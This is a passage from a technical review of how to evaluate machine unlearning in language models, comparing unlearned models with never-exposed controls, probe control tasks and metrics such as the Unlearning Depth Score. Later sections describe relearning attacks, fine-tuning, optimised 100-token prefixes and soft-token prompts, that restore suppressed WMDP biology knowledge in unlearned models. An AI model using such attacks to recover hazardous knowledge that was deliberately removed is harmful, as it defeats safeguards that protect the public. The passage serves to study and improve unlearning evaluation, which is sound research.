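1 − |gain of unlearned model − gain of control| / (|gain of unlearned model| + |gain of control|)

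which penalises a mismatch in either direction. A model that gains twice as much as the control scores 0.67, and one that gains nine times as much scores 0.2. On this scale ROUGE-L averaged 0.20 and the truth ratio 0.23. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result for ROUGE-L to unlearned models that recovered far more in one epoch than the control learned.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) refine the comparison further in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, working with models that handle both images and text. Like Deeb and Roger, they test on questions left out of the fine-tuning material. They give the control the same number of examples and training steps, and count systematically faster recovery than the control's as evidence of residual knowledge. They do not count final accuracy after unlimited retraining, since almost any model can learn the material eventually.

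### Scores below the floor

If a test only measures leftover knowledge, the model that does worst on the forget set scores best. Dorna and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods illustrates this problem. Their forgetting score is the harmonic mean of four measures (extraction strength, exact memorisation, paraphrased probability and the truth ratio), each subtracted from 1 so that higher values mean less knowledge. One low value pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. The membership column below shows how closely each model's results on four membership tests match the control's.

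| Model | Forgetting | Membership match | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Never-exposed control | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, and IdkNLL trains it to reply that it doesn't know.

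A model that never read about these 20 authors scores only 0.31 for forgetting, partly because it learned the phrasing of TOFU answers from the other 180. A model that scores well above 0.31 is below the floor for knowledge, and GradDiff, at 0.97, is far below it. A harmonic mean of four parts can reach 0.97 only if each part is at least about 0.87, so GradDiff's truth ratio, on Dorna and colleagues' version of the scale, can't be above about 0.13. A model with a truth ratio of 0.13 rates the false answer roughly seven times as probable as the true one. Ignorance would not produce such a strong preference. The model must have been shaped by the true answer to avoid it this consistently, so the forget set still influences its behaviour.

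If a model treats deleted texts as far less probable than comparable texts it never saw, a membership test can single them out, as with GradDiff, whose membership match is close to zero. This can itself be a privacy problem for someone who asked a company to delete their data. A security officer who only wants the model to withhold hazardous answers may mind less, as long as the model remains useful for other work.

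Leaving the control out changes the ranking of the methods. When Dorna and colleagues combine only forgetting and general ability, GradDiff comes first with 0.87. The control's score, calculated from the same two columns, is 0.47, behind six of the eight unlearning methods. (Their table prints 0.58 for the control, which matches the average that includes membership.) A ranking that puts a model never trained on the data behind most of the unlearned ones rewards methods for overshooting. With membership included, SimNPO comes first with 0.53 and GradDiff falls to last with 0.009.

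GradDiff's poor result partly reflects how Dorna and colleagues chose the settings. They tried 27 configurations of each method and picked the best on forgetting and general ability. They reasonably left out the match with a control, since developers seldom have one to tune against, but this favours models that have gone too far. Lee and colleagues, working with the same base model and the same 20 authors, included the match with the control when they chose settings. GradDiff's membership match was then 0.79, and AltPO's was 0.95, up from 0.06. The two studies searched different settings, but the contrast suggests that models overshoot largely because developers don't know when to stop unlearning. Dorna and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should detect when a model has returned to its default behaviour and stop there.

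Chen and colleagues' results on image-and-text models show the same pattern. Their composite score, which they also call forget quality although it differs from TOFU's p-value, averages task scores, the truth ratio, answer probability and two measures of distance from the control. The full model scores 0.687 and the control 0.696, so the composite barely separates a model that saw the data from one that didn't. Gradient difference, the same method as GradDiff, scores 0.781. Plain gradient ascent, which only raises the model's error on the forget set, scores 0.774, but its general ability drops to 0.066, against 0.444 for the control. It is therefore hard to interpret differences between unlearning methods' composite scores as differences in how much they removed.

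### Patching the control's activations into the full model

Word overlap and truth ratios depend on a model's output. Lee and colleagues apply the control standard to its internal activations with the Unlearning Depth Score, which estimates how closely the unlearned model matches the control in lacking the facts at each layer. The score uses activation patching, in which a tester copies activations from one model into another partway through its computation and records how the output changes. The tester copies into the full model because it has learned the facts and can output them if the copied activations still carry them.

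The procedure works on one fact at a time, such as "historical fiction" in the answer about an author's genre:

1. The tester feeds the question and the correct answer to the full model and records the log-probability of each token in the fact.
2. The tester runs the control on the same text, copies its activations at one layer into the full model at the positions that predict the fact, and lets the remaining layers finish. The average fall in log-probability is the control's loss, Δ(control), for that layer.
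3. The tester repeats this at every layer and keeps the layers where the control's loss exceeds 0.05. At the others, the two models hardly differ on this fact.
4. The tester does the same with activations from the unlearned model, which gives Δ(unlearned).

The erasure ratio for each layer is then

erasure ratio = Δ(unlearned) / Δ(control), limited to the range 0 to 1

A ratio of 0 means that the unlearned model's activations carry the fact as well as the full model's do, and a ratio of 1 means that they lose as much as the control's do. The score for each fact is an average over the retained layers, weighted toward layers with a larger control loss, and the model's overall score is the average over all facts.

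Lee and colleagues give an example from a model trained with IdkDPO, which teaches refusals by preference training. At the last of the model's 16 layers, the control's activations lower the average log-probability of "historical fiction" by 1.713, which cuts each token's probability to about 18% of its former value on average. The unlearned model's activations lower it by 0.436, to about 65%. The erasure ratio is 0.254, and the score over all layers is 0.209. A simpler method, which converts intermediate activations directly into words through the model's output layer, gave 0.801 for the same fact. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations enough to disrupt the direct reading, but the later layers of the full model could still decode them.

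On the two pools of 30 models, the Unlearning Depth Score has an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the truth ratio. This means it ranks about 874 of the 900 pairs correctly, against 852. The lead is small, since some measures changed by more than that between the two studies. A score of 0.77 best separates the pools, and Lee and colleagues suggest it as a reference point for calling a model erased. In their comparison of methods, only AltPO (0.816) and UNDIAL (0.871), which trains a model on its own predictions with the correct tokens made less likely, scored above 0.77. UNDIAL's match with the control on membership tests was only 0.091.

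Like the probes that found almost nothing in RMU models, the score depends on activations, so it may overstate how much a method that only scrambles them has erased. Because the ratio is capped at 1, the score also can't distinguish a model whose activations lose far more than the control's from one that matches the control exactly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking general ability as well.

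Ratios are also unstable when the control does well. In a model unlearned with IdkNLL, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 and every other type scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so reaches deeper layers. But a control can often guess "yes", which makes Δ(control) in the denominator small. Even a modest disturbance of the activations would then produce a high ratio.

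### How far the validation is circular

To check that the score works at different model sizes, Lee and colleagues computed it for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had trained on different numbers of the 20 tested authors.

| Tested authors in the model's training data | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 (the full model) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 18 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
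| 10 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| None (the reference control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio in the last row is 1 regardless of what the model has learned, because that model is the control from step 2 and both losses are the same number. The first row is nearly as predictable, because copying a model's activations into itself should change nothing.

The models in the middle rows trained separately from the reference control, and their scores rise with the number of authors they didn't train on. These scores also give a rough estimate of how another never-exposed model would score. If a model's score on an author depends only on whether it trained on that author, the two middle rows imply a score of about 0.92 for unseen authors at 1B and about 0.90 at the larger sizes. A second control would then score about 0.08 to 0.10 below 1.000, even though it never trained on these authors. One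 control can't show how much controls differ from each other, so a claim of removal needs several.

The score measures resemblance to a control, and the models in the unexposed pool were trained without the forget set from the same starting point. If never-exposed models tend to resemble one another, they will score high, which would partly explain the AUC of 0.971.

The circularity is only partial, though, because some other measures that use the control separate the pools poorly. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the geometry of two models' activations, has an AUC of 0.648, and a measure of how sensitive the weights are to the data has 0.712. Lee and colleagues also rescaled four membership tests by the control's result, as the measure PrivLeak does, and the AUCs hardly changed. For example, the test based on average loss went from 0.902 to 0.891.

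In Chen and colleagues' study, comparison with a control seems to help a lot. The truth ratio by itself has an AUC of 0.814, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares a model's truth ratios with a control's, reaches 0.991. Some of that gain probably comes from using the whole distribution of ratios instead of a summary, and some may come from the control's resemblance to the models in the unexposed pool.

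Developers want to apply these measures to unlearned models, but neither pool contains any, so even a perfect AUC would leave the measures' main use untested. A more independent check would use a model with known hidden knowledge, such as Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays stored in layers that the unlearning did not touch. If the Unlearning Depth Score were low on that model and high on a never-exposed one, the result would not depend on resemblance alone.

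Lee and colleagues also tried doing without the control by skipping step 2 and ranking 150 unlearned models by the average loss in step 4. The ranking agreed almost perfectly with the full score (rank correlation 0.994), so a developer who only wants to choose between methods may not need a control. However, the average loss has no fixed endpoint, so a developer who finds a loss of 1.2 can't tell whether unlearning has fallen short of, matched, or gone past the level of a model that never saw the data.

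## The view that control tasks and untrained networks can supply the floor

A never-exposed control requires a second training run, and outsiders can't make one for most released models because they don't have the training data. Probing researchers use comparisons that take less compute. They train the same probe on meaningless labels or on a network with random weights, or they train a simple classifier on the text of the questions alone. If one of these does as well as the real probe, the real probe's score is weak evidence that the language model learned anything.

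### Random labels and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations for a word depend on its context. The probes chose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, and were right about 97% of the time. ELMo might represent parts of speech, or its activations might only identify the word, in which case a probe could have learned from nearly 40,000 labelled sentences which tag usually goes with each word.

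Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe could learn in this second way. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary (each word type) one random tag, which it kept in every context. They drew the tags from the distribution of the real ones, so common tags stayed common. No rule connects different words' tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones. High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task and couldn't have done so by memorising word by word. The table gives part-of-speech tagging accuracies, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo.

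| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with its weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. The larger probe memorises better, which may explain its small lead on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units cut memorisation by 12 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the usual remedy for overly powerful probes, but here it lowered the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1.

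Their second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control version (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

Testers can attach random labels to any feature that repeats between training and test items. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which of a model's hidden states, the activations at single points in the network, recover a correct answer. States at some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by identifying the position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among the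 states at each position, which keeps that position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Selectivity against the stricter control was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, averaging 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### When the network helps to learn random labels

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn them, since a language model's training text doesn't teach it that "run" is a determiner. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this assumption fails. They turned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, into its own probe by putting 200 trained vectors in front of each sentence and having the network output the tag. They compared this trained prefix with two ordinary probes, running all three on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

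| Probe | Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | Pretrained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained prefix | Random weights | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Multilayer probe | Pretrained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Multilayer probe | Random weights | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | Pretrained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Linear probe | Random weights | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

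With the trained prefix, the probe scored 74.48% on the random tags when it used the pretrained network, but only 7.66% when it used the random network, about a point above always guessing the most common tag. If the probe alone had learned the tags, the two scores would have been about the same. The pretrained network must therefore have contributed most of the ability to memorise, probably because its activations make each word easy to identify.

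The two controls also rank the probes differently. The trained prefix has the worst selectivity of the three on the pretrained network, because it learned so many random tags. But it ranks best by its score on the random network, because it could hardly learn the real task without a pretrained network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trust the random-network control more.

Accuracy on random labels thus depends on both the probe and the network. An unlearning procedure that scrambles activations can lower the probe's accuracy on real and random labels by different amounts. Selectivity would then rise or fall without any change in what the model has stored.

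### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper recommends guarding against similar mistakes in language models by running the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If B is the number of random networks,

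p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the tested one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The first trial used BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer of BERT, probes trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing. But no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of 100 random versions of BERT. In a second trial, with part-of-speech tags, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.

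A random network does well on such tasks because different words still produce different activations, and a probe with enough labelled reviews can learn that "dreadful" goes with negative ones. For the same reason, a tested model that fails to beat the random networks may still have learned the subject. The paper makes this point about BERT, whose other layers do contain information about parts of speech, although much of it is available from the words before the network processes them.

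In one drug-discovery study, this control revealed a problem that random labels had missed. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a model that builds candidate drug molecules from documented chemical reactions. They trained linear probes for eleven properties on its activations for 32,054 molecules. The probe for drug-likeness reached an R² of 0.586, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Probes for the yes-or-no properties had AUCs of up to 1.000. With shuffled labels, these fell to chance, between 0.49 and 0.52, which suggested that the probes were detecting real information in the activations.

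A S and colleagues then ran the same probes on an untrained network of the same design. The probes scored 0.581 on drug-likeness, and no property gained more than 0.036 from training. By then they had lost the trained model's weights but still had its activations, and the untrained control needs only the architecture. They used one random initialisation, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between untrained networks, but that variation is unlikely to make a gain of 0.005 meaningful.

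The random-label control gave a clean result because the probes were computing drug-likeness from the molecule's structure, not memorising. Both networks receive that structure as input. An untrained network is a suitable control for any property that the input determines in this way. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses a randomly initialised language model as the "practical floor" for its probes, and its prompts also contain the measurements to be classified.

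The text of a good question about hazardous knowledge doesn't determine the answer. An untrained network can pass clues such as the length of the options or a telling word to a probe, but it has no knowledge of biology from which to infer the answer. Without such clues, the probe would score no better than guessing, even if any biology graduate could answer half of the questions.

### Classifiers that see only the text

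Testers can also leave the network out. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model's activations carry information about who wrote a text, and compares the probes with four simpler classifiers. Two use short sequences of characters or words, one uses 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation, and one uses the average of the input embeddings, the vectors a network looks up for each token before its layers process the text.

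A classifier on embeddings can overturn a result, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed when it re-examined claims that language models can report on their own internal states. In one experiment, models predicted labels for how strongly they held one belief against a competing one, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. A linear probe given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models. For Gemma 3 27B, on labels for the correct belief, the probe was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. The models could therefore have produced their answers from the words in the prompt, without any access to their own states.

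Embeddings are a risky baseline for absent knowledge, however, because they come from training. In its third trial, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so they had learned some geography. Passing the tokens through layers with random weights lowered the R² to about 0.38. Likewise, if a model trained on the forget set, that data may have helped shape its embeddings of pathogen names. A tester who subtracts the score of those embeddings then subtracts some of the knowledge the test is meant to find. Classifiers on character sequences or text statistics avoid this problem because they use nothing from the model.

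*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses a text classifier and random labels as controls in a test for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. A probe tries to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model is unlikely to have seen. Because the probe could succeed by detecting differences in topic or style, Braun compares it with a classifier that uses average embeddings, character sequences, surface statistics and the probabilities that a separate reference model assigns to the text. The reference model must not have trained on the candidate texts, so the baseline includes a never-exposed model, although that model doesn't have to resemble the tested one. Braun also repeats the analysis with random labels, where any success points to a fault in the procedure.

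Subtracting this baseline can cause false alarms. Braun simulated data with no contamination and used a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, based on the largest gap between probe and baseline at any layer. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 text features in the baseline, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. Adding features lowered the baseline classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, because it had more weights to estimate from the same number of examples. The weaker baseline left a larger gap, which led to more false alarms.

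Braun therefore compares how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and corrects it with a placebo, a comparison between two halves of the unseen questions. On real models the correction varied more than the random-label distribution he tested against, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times as large. Including this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and he reports no contamination in any of the models. His experiments are about exposure to benchmark texts, but a knowledge probe with a text-only floor has the same weakness, because the floor depends on how well the tester builds the classifier. A probe on a never-exposed control avoids this mismatch because it is the same size as the probe on the tested model and is trained the same way.

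### What each control rules out

| Control | What changes | What it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, on items that repeat between training and test | The labels | A probe that memorises items one by one | Clues and general knowledge |
| Random labels, on new questions | The labels | Some leaks from the training questions into the test | Clues and general knowledge |
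| Real labels shuffled among items that share a feature | The labels | A probe that relies on that feature | Clues the tester has not thought of, and general knowledge |
| Untrained network | The model's weights | Clues that survive a pass through random layers | Clues that only a trained model can use, and general knowledge |
| Classifier on the text alone | The network is absent | Clues in wording, length and style | Clues that need understanding, and general knowledge |
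| Never-exposed control | The training data | All of the above, and answers inferred from the retain set | Chance differences between training runs, and gains from repairing damage |

### Why random labels can't reveal inference

General knowledge appears among the gaps of every cheap control in the table. For random labels, the reason follows from Hewitt and Liang's own account of how well a probe can do on them. Let r be the share of test items that also occur in the training items, and c the accuracy from chance. Then

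highest expected accuracy on random labels = r + (1 − r) · c

In part-of-speech tagging, r is high because most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. A knowledge probe is normally trained on one set of questions and tested on another, as Li and colleagues' probe on WMDP was. Then r is 0 and the best possible accuracy is c, because the random letter for a new question is unrelated to anything the probe has learned. Selectivity on a four-option test is therefore the probe's accuracy minus 25%.

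*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort evidence into three states. On the real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 for a model with 90 million parameters to 0.91 for two of the Qwen models. On shuffled labels, every model scored between 0.326 and 0.341, averaging 0.332, about chance for three classes. This rules out some faults in the procedure, but the control gives nearly the same accuracy whatever the model has learned. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a visual benchmark a random letter from A to D, and found a selectivity above 25 points where the model produces its answer. Because the probes were tested on questions they hadn't trained on, random-label accuracy was presumably near 25%, so the selectivity is close to real-label accuracy minus chance.

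So the third view, like the first, measures from guessing. If a probe on a never-exposed control scored 40% on new questions, its selectivity would be 15 points, all from clues and generic inference.

As a rough simplification, a score breaks down into parts:

accuracy = guessing + clues in the text + generic inference + exposure

On new questions, random labels remove only the first part. An untrained network or a text classifier removes the first and some of the second. A never-exposed control can remove everything except exposure, because it has the same general knowledge as the tested model. The parts are not strictly additive, since a question that a model could answer either from a clue or from biology belongs to both. But the order in which the controls remove the parts doesn't depend on their exact sizes.

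An untrained network is, in effect, a never-exposed control whose forget set is all of the training data. Subtracting its score from the trained network's score measures what training as a whole contributed. That was the right comparison for SynFlowNet, because A S and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned any chemistry. Someone testing whether dangerous virology knowledge has been removed needs to know what one part of the training data contributed, but most of the gap between a trained and an untrained network comes from the rest of the data.

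The floor from an untrained network can also be too high. A trained network may discard surface details that a random one passes on, and a probe can use those details. For example, Hewitt and Liang found that a probe scored 96.6% on part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from ELMo's word embeddings passed through an untrained network. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech at that layer.

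Random labels remain useful for finding faults. If two copies of a question share a random letter, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe will beat chance on random labels, which reveals the leak. This check would miss near-duplicates with different letters, so the tester should first group near-duplicates and give each group one letter.

Shuffling answers within groups can control for more than plain random labels can. On WMDP's biology questions, where the longest option is often correct, a tester could group the questions by the letter of the longest option and shuffle the correct answers within each group. A probe that relied only on length would score about the same on the shuffled answers as on the real ones, so its selectivity would be near zero. The tester could do the same for any other clue they can name. The method doesn't work for textbook biology,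 because no one can sort the questions by how much of the answer a model could work out from textbook knowledge.

Text classifiers and untrained networks are most informative as controls when they match the tested model. If a text classifier does as well as a probe on an unlearned model, the probe's score is no evidence of retained knowledge, and the developer has no reason to train a never-exposed control to explain it. If the probe clearly beats both the text classifier and the untrained network, the model uses something it learned in training, but the tester still has to find out whether it came from the forget set.

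### Combining the two kinds of control

Control tasks change the labels and keep the model, while never-exposed controls change the model and keep the labels. A tester who has a never-exposed control can do both. Write R for a probe's accuracy on the real labels and N for its accuracy on the random ones. Then

combined measure = selectivity(tested) − selectivity(control model)

= [R(tested) − N(tested)] − [R(control) − N(control)]

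= [R(tested) − R(control)] − [N(tested) − N(control)]

The first bracket in the last line is the excess over the floor. The second corrects that excess for any difference in how easily a probe can memorise labels from the two models.

Suppose that 40% of the questions in a four-option test also appear among the probe's training questions. A probe that memorises perfectly would then score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%, on random labels. Suppose also that the tested model scores 80% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 25 points, while the never-exposed control scores 76% and 54%, for a selectivity of 22. The 3-point difference is the estimate of what exposure added. A tester with only the first model would have credited all 25 points to the model's knowledge, although 22 of them also appear in the control, which never saw the forget set.

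With 1,000 test questions, and treating the errors in the four scores as independent, the combined measure also has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a result of 3 points could easily be chance. The standard error of the plain 4-point excess is about 1.9 points. Asking both models the same questions cancels some of the errors, but the correction still reduces precision, so it is worth making only when a probe can learn the random labels. On new questions, N is close to chance for both models, so the second bracket is close to zero and the combined measure is about the same as the plain excess.

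Hewitt and Liang's results are a real example, with an untrained network in place of the never-exposed control. Selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the combined measure is 10.8. Only 0.3 of those points come from accuracy on real tags. The other 10.5 come from random tags, on which the probe scored 65.2% with ELMo and 75.7% with the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, so the probe must rely on grammatical information to reach its accuracy on real tags.

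That inference is reasonable for parts of speech, but it would be dangerous in a test of unlearning. A procedure that scrambles activations could also make questions harder to identify, which would lower N for the tested model without leaving any more hazardous knowledge in it. The combined measure would then be positive even if the two models did equally well on the real questions. When the combined measure is much larger than the plain excess, the tester should check the two random-label scores before attributing the difference to exposure.

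## Whether fine-tuning and optimised prompts recover knowledge or supply it

When a model scores higher after fine-tuning or with an optimised prompt, the attack may have recovered hidden knowledge or supplied new knowledge. Running the same attack on a never-exposed control can distinguish these cases, because any gain in the control must come from the attack itself or from general knowledge that the attack made easier to use.

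### Fine-tuning a model that never saw the facts

Feng and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning can teach a never-exposed model. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed, and 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly.

They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that help a model trained on some of the authors answer questions about the others. They reason that each question is about a different person, so learning one answer shouldn't help with another. With ten questions per author, that is true only if they kept each author's questions on the same side of the split, which they don't report doing. If they drew the questions at random, a held-out question had a 37% chance of sharing its author with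 at least one of 100 fine-tuning questions. The chance rises to 61% with 200 questions and 93% with 500.

The gain could therefore come from facts about the same authors, from patterns that run through all of TOFU, or from practice with multiple-choice questions. The first source matters most for applying the result elsewhere, because a typical relearning test on TOFU rules it out by fine-tuning the model on retained authors and asking about forgotten ones. If Feng and colleagues split the questions at random, their experiment overstates the floor for such a test. The floor also depends on the kind of fact. Deeb and Roger's never-exposed model stayed close to guessing after fine-tuning on random birthdays, which follow no pattern.

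A second experiment by Feng and colleagues is some evidence for recovery. They fine-tuned two unlearned models on retain-set material in two formats, multiple-choice questions and longer documents. One model had been unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions about biology, and the other with RMU on longer documents. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. If fine-tuning only taught biology, the same format should have worked better for both models. That the better format depended on the unlearning data suggests that the attack was partly undoing the suppression. The evidence is weak because the two models also differ in unlearning method. A tester who adds a never-exposed control should fine-tune it in both formats and compare each result with the unlearned model's result in the same format.

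### What a 100-token prompt can carry

Prompts leave the weights alone, so they seem less likely to teach a model anything. Feng and colleagues argue that they can, using the 100-token prefix with which Łucki and colleagues raised an RMU model to 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits to record. Recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions therefore takes

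1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so the choice of each token in the prefix can carry about 15 bits, and the whole prefix can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

On this estimate, the prefix has just enough room to hold the answers, and the attack might be supplying them.

The first figure is too high, which actually helps their case. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right for nothing. If the correct letters are evenly spread, the smallest amount of information that allows accuracy a is

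bits per question = 2 − h(1 − a) − (1 − a) · log₂ 3

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 55% accuracy this comes to 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The prefix has room for nearly four times as much.

But room is not enough. The search that wrote the prefix must also have had access to the answers, and it worked from fewer than ten questions. The answers to seven four-option questions contain 14 bits. Let x be the prefix, D the tuning questions with their answers, M the models that the search used, and Y the answers to all the other questions. The search computes x from D, M and some random choices, so

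I(x; Y | D, M) = 0

Any information in the prefix about the other answers must have come from the tuning questions or from the models. Łucki and colleagues' attack used both the unlearned model and the original Zephyr, because the search also rewarded prefixes that brought the unlearned model's activations close to the original's. The original could answer many of the other questions, but the search compared activations only on the handful of tuning questions, so the prefix had very little opportunity to pick up the answers to the more than 1,200 others.

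A prefix can also raise the score without containing any biological knowledge. For example, an instruction to pick the longest option takes only a few tokens and easily beats guessing on these questions. Counting a prefix's bits can't distinguish one that supplies a test-taking habit from one that recovers suppressed knowledge.

To support their argument, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that model. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the original Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, a gain of about 177 correct answers.

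This search used a model that had trained on the entire test, so the answers could have leaked into the prefix in a way they couldn't in Łucki and colleagues' attack. The result doesn't establish that they did. The original Llama had never gone through unlearning and probably knew a good deal of the biology, so the prefix may only have made it better at multiple-choice questions. A tester could check this by tuning a second prefix on the same seven questions using the original Llama. If that prefix also brought the score to about 54%, the overfitting would not have contributed to the score.

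Random labels allow a more direct test of whether a prefix can carry answers. The tester would overfit a copy of Llama to randomly reassigned answer letters, tune a prefix on that copy, and count how often the original Llama, given the prefix, chose the reassigned letters on questions outside the tuning set. Without information from the prefix, it would choose them about 25% of the time. Knowledge of biology could not raise that rate, so a clear excess would show that the prefix had carried answers from the copy to the original.

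Neither experiment would show how much of the RMU model's 53.9% came from hidden knowledge. The tester would need to run the same attack on a never-exposed control, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which start at about 40%. The search should tune a new prefix for the control, using the same questions and number of steps, because a prefix written for another model may work badly on it and make the floor too low. If the control reached 53%, the RMU model would exceed it by less than one point, and the attack would be no evidence of retained knowledge. If the control reached only 43%, the difference would be about 11 points.

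Scores also depend on how testers read the model's answer. Feng and colleagues report that the same kind of prompt attack scores 53.9% when the most probable letter counts as the answer, but 26.3% when they check the model's open-ended response. Similarly, after fine-tuning attacks, letter accuracy returned to about the original model's level, but accuracy measured by the probability of each option's full text did not, especially for NPO. An attack that restored the facts should have raised scores in every format, unless the model's ability to write had also suffered. A control needs its own score in each format, because clues and guessing contribute different amounts.

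### Prompts tuned on the answer itself

Counting is more useful when the search is for a prompt that produces a known answer. The adversarial compression ratio, a measure Feng and colleagues recommend, divides the number of tokens in an answer by the number in the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it exactly, so a ratio above 1 means the answer is longer than the prompt. On WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr, 1.58 for a version unlearned with NPO and 1.25 for one unlearned with RMU. On chemistry, which none of the models had unlearned, the original and the RMU version both had a median of 1.67.

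Feng and colleagues say that a positive result on such a test strongly suggests that the information is present. This may be too strong a conclusion for short, predictable answers, which a model can complete from a brief prompt whether or not it trained on them. A Zephyr model never exposed to the material might also score above 1 on the biology questions, so the RMU version's score of 1.25 could be no higher than the false-positive floor.

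A control has already overturned one result of this kind. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested prompts made of soft tokens, which are vectors that the attacker inserts where word-piece embeddings would normally go. These vectors need not match any real text. For each TOFU question, they optimised soft tokens until the model produced the target answer, doubling the number of tokens whenever the search failed. The table gives the average number needed.

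| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, range over seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No two models with the same architecture differed significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.509). Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so its first row is a clean false-positive floor. The attack drew answers about TOFU's invented people from Llama 2 as easily as from a model trained on them. A tester who attacked only the unlearned models would have concluded that all seven methods had failed. Some may well have failed, but this attack is no evidence that they did.

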